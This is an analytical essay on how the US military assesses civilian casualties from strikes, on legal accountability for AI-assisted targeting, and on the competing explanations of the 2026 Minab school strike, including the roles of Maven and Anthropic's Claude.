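| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Civilians present but undetected | About 20% of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |

More than half of the accepted cases involved someone who entered the target area after the weapon was fired, which a camera pointed at the target can record. An inquiry that relies on video will tend to miss mistakes in identifying the target, because the footage cannot show that the "fighters" inside a house were a family.

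Assessors rejected some reports of civilian deaths on little evidence. They dismissed one report, from a January 2017 strike in Mosul, because 82 seconds of footage showed no deaths. The military acknowledged the casualties in 2020, after years of follow-up by the newspaper, which counted 16 dead. Assessors closed another case because they could not find the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha, which appeared on Google Maps as "Sihah". In a review of 80 assessments, reporters found a dozen in which the military had failed to find an easily located place or seemed to have looked in the wrong one. The reporters had included cases with high reported tolls, so their sample cannot give the error rate for all rejections.

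Carelessness could explain each of these mistakes, but a failed map search, a missing video and a wrong coordinate in a strike log all lead assessors to close the case. When the default is rejection, even random errors lower the count, whatever the assessors want.

Other testimony comes closer to motivated reasoning. A former Air Force intelligence officer told The New York Times that operators in Talon Anvil, a secret strike cell in Syria, pressed analysts to report weapons that would justify a strike, and asked for another analyst if the first did not see what they wanted. This is like rerunning software until it gives the wanted label. The officer and a former member of the task force also said that the cell had drone cameras turned away shortly before impact. A senior official replied that bad strikes were rare and that the military had removed people who showed poor judgement.

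### The standard of proof in practice

Congress required an independent study of the whole system, which the research organisation RAND carried out. For *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 people, including officials, operators and aid workers, and examined assessments, investigations and strike data. They found that when the military assessed reports of civilian casualties from strikes on buildings, the standard it applied in practice was often higher than "more likely than not". The military tended to call a report not credible if its own video showed no civilian casualties, although video rarely shows who is under a collapsed roof. In one comparison from Afghanistan in 2010, reviews of aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found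 them.

Video that shows no casualties may prove little, so assessors need to know how often video misses casualties before they treat it as evidence against a report. Suppose 600 of 1,000 reports are true. If video misses the casualties in 19 of every 21 true cases, it will show nothing in about 543 of them, and also in the 400 false ones. A report with an empty video would still be more likely true than not, at 58%, and should pass. The 21 cases may overstate the problem, because ground teams may have gone where they suspected that the video had missed something. If video missed only half of the true cases, the chance that such a report was true would fall to 43%, and rejecting it would be right.

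Official counts of civilian deaths can be far lower than outside counts. For 2019, McNerney and colleagues compared the military's figure of 21 civilian deaths in Syria with outside estimates of 490 to 1,118 from the monitoring group Airwars. For Afghanistan, the military counted 108 and the United Nations 559. The true figures may not be close to the higher estimates. Airwars relies mainly on local news and social media and has no access to flight records, so it may attribute another force's strike to the US-led coalition. The military has those records but rarely had anyone on the ground.

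Neither kind of source can establish the full toll or the true rate of wrongful rejection. More than 1,500 of the assessments were not in the newspaper's sample, and censors had blacked out parts of those it received. Reporters reached only places where they could travel and find survivors. Each file starts with a report of harm, so a strike that killed a family has no file if nobody reported the deaths. Even if an assessment mentions no discipline, a reprimand may be recorded elsewhere.

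### The case for internal inquiry

Militaries have good reasons to investigate their own strikes. They can check what the crew believed against intercepted calls, drone video and the crew's messages, while an outsider may not know which country's aircraft dropped the bomb. Military investigators can sometimes inspect the site too, as they did twice after a 2017 coalition strike in west Mosul killed more than 100 civilians.

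Another reason is that fear of punishment can discourage candour. An analyst who had an unspoken doubt about a target may be the only person who knows of it, and may not admit it if doing so could end their career. McNerney and colleagues found that service members were apprehensive about investigations, with some cause, since several had led to recommendations for discipline. They also judged that the vast majority of civilian casualties caused by US forces were accidents, or losses accepted as proportionate. Investigators who treat every witness as a suspect could learn less about how to prevent further civilian casualties.

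Neither argument requires the command that carried out the strike to judge the result. Said worked outside the chain of command of the people involved, yet he had the classified evidence and their sworn testimony. Secrecy also limits the learning that candour is supposed to serve. Interviewees told McNerney and colleagues that people involved in an incident usually never saw the findings, and that investigators treated each case as a separate event. Operational commanders did receive the full classified Kabul report, but the public received only the fact sheet and cannot check which warnings the strike cell missed.

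### The reforms and the cuts

In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new centre for civilian protection and standard procedures for reporting harm. RAND's lead author had just described the existing data management as "a hot mess" of spreadsheets on shared drives, in Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022). That August, the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* added assessment cells, teams to study the civilian environment, and red teams to challenge a target's identification before a strike.

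The 2023 instruction responded to several of the failures in the files. It barred people directly involved in a strike from reviewing it, told assessors to search a wide enough area and time period, and made clear that a finding of harm did not depend on imagery. It also told commands to write "reports" instead of "allegations" and to avoid calling them "credible" or "non-credible". By October 2024 the department had filled nearly all of the 166 new posts, according to CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in conflict.

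The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reported in September 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the civilian harm units. Several teams had together lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials cited these cuts when describing the Pentagon's still-unpublished inquiry into the Minab school strike.

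The cuts also matter after a strike. Central Command hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its campaign against Iran. If one target in a hundred led to a report of civilian harm, that day alone would produce about ten cases. A single specialist handling them would have little time to interview witnesses or challenge a strike log, and would depend on the units that carried out the strikes for most of the evidence.

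### What an AI-assisted strike has to leave behind

When software helped choose the target, investigators need its records as well as video and messages. These include the version of the model, the data it received, the date of each item, the score it gave the target and the threshold in force. If staff used a language model, investigators need the prompts and the text it produced at the time. They also need to know what was on the approver's screen and which outputs people changed or rejected.

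In a hypothetical case, a missile destroys a clinic that the target folder lists as a command post. The surviving file contains the coordinates, the label "command post" and the approver's signature. At least three different sequences of events would produce the same file.

| Source of the error | What happened | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An old database entry still listed a command post, and the model repeated it | The inputs, with their dates |
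| Model | Current inputs showed a clinic, but the model mislabelled it | The inputs and the saved model, run again together |
| User | The model's label was "clinic", and an analyst changed it | The original output and the log of changes |

The remedy depends on what caused the error. The armed force might have to update its database if an entry was out of date, retest the model if it misidentified the target, or restrict who can change a label if an analyst changed one wrongly. The cause also affects whether responsibility falls on the database's managers, the software's supplier or the analyst. Without the log, each can blame another, and an honest investigator cannot tell who is right. If the entry was out of date, a record of the screen would also show whether the approver could see how old it was.

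Staff have to save these records at the time. If someone corrects the database after the strike, the entry that caused the error is lost unless someone kept an earlier copy. If the supplier has updated the model, running the old inputs through the new version tests different software. Even ordinary records have been hard to retrieve. During the campaign against Islamic State, the military replaced the tool that stored its strike video, and McNerney and colleagues recount that one official had to fly to another country to collect a hard copy of the database.

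The Department of Defense's 2023 instruction lists the minimum data that commands must keep about each case, including the date, place, munition, units, casualties and lessons learned. The list does not include software, model versions or scores. Other rules or contracts may require those records, but a command could complete every item on the list without recording that AI was involved.

Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* proposes that post-strike reviews be required to disclose information about algorithms, and that independent investigators have binding access, as in civil aviation. Aviation investigators can work that way partly because airliners carry flight recorders. Investigators with access to the clinic's file would find only the coordinates, the label and the signature, unless the armed force had required, before the strike, that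 the system keep the rest of the record.

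## What the law asks of commanders and states

The law of war judges commanders largely on what they knew, or could have found out, before they attacked. The scores, labels and reports in a target folder are therefore evidence for a court deciding whether anyone broke the law, as well as for an inquiry into why a missile hit the wrong building.

### Four duties

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that stores arms can therefore stop being a lawful target once the arms are removed. If in doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one.

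The rule on verification requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack, which can include the staff who prepare the target folder, to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. West (2024) recounts in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that states argued over the word "feasible" when they drafted the rule. Some, such as the United Kingdom, took it to mean whatever was practically possible in the circumstances, including those that affect the operation's success. The Red Cross objects in its commentary on the treaty that this reading could put success ahead of protecting civilians.

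What is feasible also depends on time, which an armed force partly controls. A headquarters that plans 1,000 strikes a day leaves little time for each, but it chose that pace, and it can usually postpone an attack on a building because the target won't move.

Proportionality depends on the civilian harm and military advantage the commander expected, not on how many people died. Even if an attack would be proportionate, the commander must take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, such as using a smaller bomb or waiting until a street is empty.

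Finally, states must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces and prosecute where the evidence supports it. This duty does not cover civilian deaths where no crime is suspected, so it may never apply if an armed force classifies a strike as an accident before examining it.

### States outside Additional Protocol I

The usual wording of these duties comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. All three are still bound by the older treaties they have ratified and by customary law, the rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law.

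| Duty | Additional Protocol I | What binds states outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | Customary law |
| Verify and take precautions | Article 57 | Customary law |
| Respect proportionality | Articles 51 and 57 | Customary law |
| Investigate and punish | Articles 85 to 87 | The 1949 Geneva Conventions for the gravest crimes, customary law for others |
| Answer for the armed forces | Article 91 | The 1907 Hague Convention IV for its parties, customary law for all |

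Customary rules are as binding as treaties, but their exact content is more open to argument. The United States has disputed the method the Red Cross used to compile its list of these rules. Until 2023, the Pentagon denied in its law of war manual that customary law required attackers to presume that a person or object was civilian when in doubt. In a revision that year, it told commanders to presume that people and objects were protected unless the available information indicated otherwise.

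### When a commander may rely on software

None of these rules forbids staff from using software. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may rely on automated tools for parts of a legal judgement but cannot transfer responsibility for it to a machine.

Under West's proposed test, the duty to verify requires staff to use a system where feasible if it would identify targets better than they could without it. A commander who relies on a system that would do worse than the available analysts breaks the law, even if no civilian dies. To make this comparison, the commander has to know how well the system tells civilians from fighters in that place, how often someone updates its data, and how it weighs new information against old. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) applies a similar test to autonomous weapons and puts the burden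 of proof on the state that wants to use them.

An armed force can meet that burden only if it has tested both the software and its staff on comparable cases, and few have published figures from either kind of test.

### An output as a defence

The best-known precedent for judging commanders on the information they had is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. In 1948, a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge concerning this destruction, finding that he could honestly have thought it necessary given how things looked to him at the time. Later courts have put more weight on how commanders handle their information. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably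 well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the information available.

The date and score on a recorded AI recommendation support the claim that the commander really believed the target was military, and its official source supports the claim that the belief was reasonable. But a defendant may need only the first claim. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) explains that a soldier who attacks an ambulance in the genuine belief that it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. The attack can still break the rules on distinction and verification if the mistake was unreasonable.

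The 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz shows that a breach of the law of armed conflict is not always a war crime. US investigators found that some of those involved had failed to comply with that law, but they found no war crime because nobody had known that the target was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

An approver who engages in motivated reasoning sincerely believes the conclusion, and that sincerity can defeat a charge of war crimes. But the belief may still be unreasonable, and a tribunal can assess its reasonableness without establishing a motive.

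### Two files with the same score

In an invented example, a system labels two walled yards "drone workshop" and displays 92% confidence for each. Last month, staff checked sites with this label and found that a quarter were not workshops. A liaison officer has reported displaced families living in both yards. Two approvers each order a strike, and each strike kills 12 civilians.

| | First file | Second file |
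|---|---|---|
| Test result | In the folder, with no comment | Approver notes that one label in four is wrong |
| Report of families | In the folder, with no reply | Staff call the officer, who says the families left yesterday |
| New evidence | None | That morning's photograph shows drone parts and no families |
| Time before approval | Four minutes | Three hours |
| Why civilians died | The families were still there | The families came back after the photograph |

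Of 1,000 sites with this label, 750 would be workshops. Suppose liaison officers report families at 30 of those workshops and at 100 of the other 250 sites. Someone who took both the test result and such a report into account would put the chance that the site is a workshop at 30 in 130, or 23%, despite the 92% on the screen. Suppose also that checks like those in the second file would support a strike on 27 of those 30 workshops and 3 of those 100 other sites. In total, 30 sites would then pass, and 27 of them, or 90%, would be workshops.

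A defence lawyer could cite the 92% score in either case. It would not help the first approver much, because the same folder held two good reasons to doubt it. The second file shows that a phone call and a photograph were feasible, so the first approver's strike probably breached the duty to verify.

Whether the first approver also committed a crime depends on what they were thinking. If they believed the report and struck anyway, they knew they were attacking civilians. If they thought it might be true and struck anyway, they were reckless. If they never opened it, they were negligent. A log could record whether they opened the report and how long they kept it open, but not what they thought of it.

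The second approver can make a good case that the mistake was honest and reasonable. A 10% chance of error remained, but the law does not specify how much doubt should rule out a strike. The approver should still have allowed for the possible presence of families when judging whether the strike was proportionate.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The first route to responsibility is to prosecute an individual for a war crime. A prosecutor must prove both a prohibited act, such as an attack on civilians, and a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, but under customary law recklessness is sometimes enough. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations that nobody intended or recklessly risked, and that no one should face criminal punishment for those.

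Decision support makes it harder to prove the accused's state of mind, because the accused can say they trusted the system. To show recklessness, a prosecutor would have to establish that the accused knew the system might be wrong about this kind of target. Knowing that all software makes mistakes would hardly be enough, since all intelligence contains mistakes too. Repeated errors weaken this excuse. Heller points out that an operator who keeps using a system after seeing it behave unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance.

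The person who knows that a weapon is faulty may not be the officer who uses it. Heller imagines an autonomous weapon that misidentifies police uniforms as military ones. The officer who activated it did not know about the fault, but the programmer who tested it did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. A conviction might be difficult because aiding and abetting normally requires that someone commit a crime, and the officer did not. The International Criminal Court's statute also covers people who commit a crime through someone who is not criminally responsible, but a prosecutor would have to prove more than the programmer's knowledge of the fault.

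National military law can cover conduct that the law of war crimes does not. US military law, for example, criminalises negligent dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. The first approver could face trial under such rules even if they had never opened the report.

### Commanders who fail to prevent or punish

A commander who orders a crime is directly responsible for it. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is responsible when subordinates commit war crimes and the commander knew or had reason to know, but did not take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or punish the people who committed them. The prosecutor does not always have to name those people. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that it could be enough to show that they belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

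Command responsibility requires a crime by a human subordinate, since a machine cannot commit one. Suppose a commander lowers a system's threshold to get more targets, and an approver honestly trusts the longer list. If the approver has committed no crime, the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent one. A prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly for lowering the threshold, and prove what the commander intended or knew would follow.

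The software can also supply evidence against a commander. If an analyst has been changing "clinic" to "command post" to get strikes approved, and a weekly report lists the altered labels, a commander who receives that report has reason to know what the analyst is doing. West expects commanders to understand how a system works, use it as intended and respond when it fails. These standards are sensible, but failing to meet them is not by itself a war crime.

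### The state's own responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers disobey orders. A claimant generally has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it breached an international obligation, but does not have to prove that any individual had criminal intent. The state must then make reparation. In the first invented file, the failure to verify could make the state responsible even if the approver was only careless.

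West relies on state responsibility when no individual is guilty, but state responsibility covers only some of those cases. If the second approver did everything feasible and made a reasonable mistake, the state may not have breached any obligation, and the families of the 12 dead may have no legal claim. Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was criminally to blame.

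Proving a breach is hard because the state holds the evidence. A claimant might need records that the state treats as secret and may not have kept. Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on AI early in the targeting cycle can obscure how the decision to use force came about.

The claimant also needs a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the airliner that the Vincennes had shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, before any judgment, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

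### Heller and Bo on the gap

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a crime, but the same thing happens when a soldier without AI makes an honest mistake. This accountability gap would be a reason to reject the weapons only if they made more of these errors than people, who in combat are often tired, frightened and biased. Heller also sees an advantage in the problem of many hands, because the more people who work on a system, the more likely it is that one of them knew about the fault.

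In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), Marta Bo (2025) agrees that an accountability gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. The gap persists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm and governments have lacked the will to deal with unintended harm. Bo argues that the word "mistake" can hide failures throughout a targeting process. The person who estimates casualties can feel that the commander forced the figure down, the commander can rely on the figure, and both can blame the intelligence. AI increases the number of people who can shift the blame.

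Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine error cleanly, since each can cause the other and there are few statistics on human error in targeting. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting. Bo fears that future courts will either find nobody responsible or, as has happened after some aviation accidents, blame the operator nearest to the machine. To avoid both outcomes, courts would have to reconsider who carries out an attack if software helps select the target, when failing to supervise a system is a crime, and which harms its developers and users could foresee.

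Heller replies that decision support improves soldiers' choices if it helps them identify targets more accurately, and that over-trusting it does harm only when it is wrong. Ignoring good advice can also kill civilians. This is a fair answer to the claim that decision support always weakens human judgement, but it does not address Bo's argument about criminal responsibility.

Heller's comparison also does not specify how to count errors. Suppose staff without AI strike 100 targets in a week and get 10 wrong, while staff with AI strike 1,000 and get 50 wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of mistaken strikes for which perhaps nobody is criminally responsible is five times as high. Whether the gap has grown depends on whether one counts errors per strike or in total. The families of the dead have reason to care about the total. A defender of the system could reply that the 950 accurate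 strikes may have shortened the war.

Bo's argument is most persuasive where AI divides knowledge among several people. In a changed version of the first file, the developer knows one label in four is wrong, the liaison officer knows about the families, and the approver sees only "92%". One person who knew all of this and ordered the strike would be reckless. The same knowledge split among three people may leave none of them guilty, because criminal law does not normally add together what different people knew. Heller's point about many hands helps only if at least one person knew enough and contributed to the attack, and the developer knew a general error rate but had never heard of this yard.

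Organisations divided knowledge in this way long before AI, as the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes showed. A single score makes this division easier, because the approver can act without seeing the evidence behind it. But software could also display the error rate and the liaison officer's report beside the score. An approver who then ignored them would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake.

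### Suppliers and their contracts

A company that supplies targeting software is not usually part of the chain of command. Its employees can be prosecuted if they knowingly help to commit war crimes, but lawsuits for damages are a more common risk. In the United States, the government contractor defence partly shields military suppliers from such lawsuits. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards, as the military had specified.

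The Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restated the three conditions for the government contractor defence. The government must have approved precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government about the equipment's dangers. The defence generally fails if the product was a stock model or if the specifications did not cover the feature that caused the harm. The court's example was an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the design.

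A standard language model sold to many customers looks like a stock model. A contract that required a vehicle detector to be 90% accurate but left the method to the supplier would resemble the air-conditioner order. The supplier would have a stronger defence if the Pentagon had approved the training data, categories and threshold, and the supplier had disclosed the known errors.

*Hencely* concerned a contractor's supervision of an employee and did not involve software. A soldier wounded in a 2016 suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan sued Fluor, the contractor that employed the bomber, for negligence. The court ruled six to three that the suit could proceed, because the government had not authorised the conduct at issue. The three dissenters argued that such suits would let courts scrutinise military decisions in a war zone. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says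 Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress could restore broader protection by law. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices.

Civilians harmed by an AI-assisted strike would have a harder case than the soldier in *Hencely*, because choosing a target is much more clearly the military's own decision. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies that had helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. It is unclear whether the companies would still be protected after *Hencely*, particularly if plaintiffs claimed that the product did not meet its specifications.

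Contracts can settle in advance who is responsible for what. A contract might make the supplier responsible for testing each version and reporting known faults, and the military responsible for keeping its target database current, setting the threshold and training approvers. The military would then be responsible for the failure if an old database entry caused a mistaken strike, while the supplier would be responsible if it had released an update without testing it. The government can also agree, under a 1958 law, to cover a contractor's liability for unusually hazardous risks. These terms cannot relieve the state of its responsibility under international law, and they do not by themselves give victims a right to sue.

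The contractor defence also affects what commanders can later claim. A supplier that wants to use the defence has a reason to warn the Pentagon in writing that, for instance, one label in four is wrong. If the person approving the strike sees that warning, it becomes harder to argue that relying on the label without further checks was reasonable. If the warning stays in a procurement office, the supplier may still have its defence and the approver may still have made an honest mistake, even though the government knew the error rate before the strike.

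## The Minab school strike and its competing explanations

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, but the US government has never publicly accepted responsibility. The most detailed account of how the school became a target comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for a September investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished.

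### From naval compound to primary school

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall appeared between the two sites sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to Military Times. By about 2017 the school had its own walls and entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

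Some US intelligence analysts noticed the changes. One detected them as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab record into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials said that Maven did in several minutes much of the work of preparing target lists that used to take staff hours.

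Nobody from Central Command's civilian harm team reviewed the site. The officials attributed this partly to Hegseth's staffing cuts and partly to a decision not to involve the team in planning. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

This account leaves Maven's role unclear. A site can "emerge" as a recommended target because software scored it against the commander's objectives, or because a planner searched for naval facilities and kept the results. The "several minutes" refers to preparing lists, not to the later checks by imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Nobody has reported how long those checks took for Minab or what information the reviewers had.

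### The morning of the strike and the death toll

A Minab resident, citing four people with direct knowledge, told Amnesty International that at about 10am school staff began calling parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike came at 10:45. Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, while Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports two or possibly three strikes. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gives an interval of about 40 minutes between two reported strikes. Two missiles fired together would reflect one decision, but a 40-minute gap might have given someone a chance to look at the result of the first strike before the second.

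The death toll varies by source and date. In March the Iranian authorities put the total at 168, according to *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026). The judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead pupils, although its figures of 66 boys and 54 girls add up to 120. On 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the total at 175 or more. In early April Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician.

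The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also lowered its figure. Its chair put the death toll at more than 168 in March, according to UN News (2026). The mission's September report put it at 157, including 123 children, citing credible independent information, according to Voice of America's *Комісія ООН звинувачує США у можливих воєнних злочинах в Ірані*. Iranian state media still used 168 in November.

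The best-supported toll is 156 or 157. The prosecutor itemised the dead, and Iranian officials had no obvious reason to revise the number down unless the first count was wrong. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist interviewed by Fox News, objected in March that only regime sources had confirmed any toll. The UN mission's count partly addresses this objection, though the mission worked without full cooperation from either government. Zand also asked why 65 boys would have been at a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, which suggests that the many reports of a "girls' school" were incomplete.

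### Blaming Iran

Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, recounts that President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike without offering evidence and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawk missiles. Iran is not known to have any. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk. Bloomberg's sources said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 11 March, Turse was reporting that a preliminary US inquiry had found a "targeting error".

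Trump had an obvious interest in blaming Iran because he had ordered the campaign that began that day. In June he said instead that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose and cited an investigation, which came close to conceding a mistake. On 14 July he told Fox News he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Every later account, including those from his own officials, conflicts with the claim that Iran fired the missile.

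Others argue that Iran shares the blame because of where it put the school. Zand said the school served the children of IRGC naval personnel and that this showed how the regime uses civilian shields. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) proposes questions for the Pentagon's inquiry, and the post's introduction raises the question of why Iran would place a school beside a military facility. The law requires a state to keep civilians away from military objectives where feasible, but a defender's breach does not release the attacker from the duty to verify the target.

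The school's location also explains this strike poorly. It could explain damage from an attack on the base, but the UN mission found that the missiles were aimed at the school building itself. The building had once been inside the compound, which could explain how the wrong label arose but not why it survived for a decade after the wall went up.

### Blaming people and not AI

By mid-March many critics suspected AI. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked it. On 18 March the news site Semafor published a different explanation, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target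 lists long before a war.

On this account, the compound was probably on a list the US military had compiled over decades. AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, so it had little to do with a fixed site that analysts had identified years earlier. Human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen an anomaly, they would normally have asked for a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new images. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

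Almost all the sources are anonymous, so their interests are hard to judge. People who built or used these systems could want to protect them, and a claim that thousands of people were at fault does not put anyone in particular at risk. The one named source, Jack Shanahan, founded Project Maven, so he has a stake in its reputation. But he is not quoted as saying the software was not at fault, and he warned about becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs".

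Much of Semafor's evidence concerns how targeting usually works, as the repeated "would have" indicates, rather than records of what happened to the Minab file. The claim that AI would have caught the error is true only of a system set up to check recent images or search the internet, since a system that accepts the database entry unchecked will repeat its mistake. Semafor's account also covers the faulty data but offers little explanation of why the later checks missed the problem, which is the stage where Bloomberg's sources place the over-reliance on AI.

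The headline therefore conflicts with the later account more than the facts do. People entered the outdated label and failed to correct it, and others may then have trusted software to notice. Nobody has reported that image recognition picked out the school, so a published figure often quoted against Maven has little bearing on this question. The figure is that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

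### What Anthropic did not know

Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven during the campaign. Semafor described it as scanning and summarising documents. The Next Web reported that in June the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and a link to the deaths of 120 children would harm its reputation with customers and staff. Amodei's statement suits Anthropic's interests, but it is also plausible, since a supplier may be unable to see how a customer uses a model on a classified network. Amodei said so little that his statement is compatible with every other explanation. Claude might have summarised the outdated record, or nobody might have used Claude on the Minab file.

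Amodei's point about the human decision does not settle much either, because a person can make the final decision from a summary that omits a crucial fact. More importantly, Amodei does not say whether Anthropic asked the Pentagon what had happened or whether its contract entitled it to an answer. A supplier that cannot find out what its model did in a failure cannot correct the model or be much help to an investigator.

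### A cascade of small failures

Bloomberg's September account is the first to describe the internal inquiry at length. In it, officials said the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than one catastrophic one. They listed outdated intelligence, the compressed timetable, cuts to civilian protection staff and some Central Command personnel's reliance on the AI in Maven.

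The speakers had direct knowledge of the inquiry, so they are better placed than Semafor's sources to describe the Minab file. They may also have had reasons to speak. Investigators whose report has sat unpublished for months might want its findings known, and officials who opposed the staffing cuts would have a reason to stress them. Attributing the strike to a combination of many small failures also puts less blame on each person involved than attributing it to a culpable decision. These possible motives don't make the account false, and Bloomberg could check part of it against commercial satellite images, which show the walls, entrances and playground.

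The officials said they could share only limited information. They did not say who approved the target, whether a lawyer reviewed it, what the approver's screen displayed or whether Claude was involved. They also did not explain how the inquiry measured "over-reliance", and a single bad strike would not establish automation bias.

Some of the listed causes probably mattered more than others. If someone had corrected the database entry in 2019, the site would presumably not have been on the list, even if the staff were rushed and trusted Maven. Without that correction, staff could have made the same mistake without Maven. If the officials are right, the software contributed mainly by letting staff prepare many more targets in the time available and by leading some of them to think that it was checking the data.

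### What staff expected Maven to flag

According to the officials, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets. It is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for data quality or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts said that the government remains primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

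Wrongly assuming that the software checks for outdated records is dangerous because a record without a warning looks the same on screen whether it passed a check or was never checked. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 target records, 50 are out of date. If the software catches 80% of these, it flags 40, and 10 of the remaining 960 records are out of date, or about 1%. Without the check, no records are flagged and 5% are out of date. A user who wrongly assumes that the check exists will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

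This error differs from the automation bias that experiments usually measure, because staff may have relied on advice that the machine was never asked to give, rather than on advice it gave. If their trainers had told them that Maven checked for old data, they made an honest error based on bad information. If nobody had told them this, they may have assumed it because the system was impressive in other ways. The assumption was also convenient when they had more than 1,000 targets to prepare, because it meant that the slow part of the work was already done. This is a possible motive, but there is no public evidence on how the belief arose.

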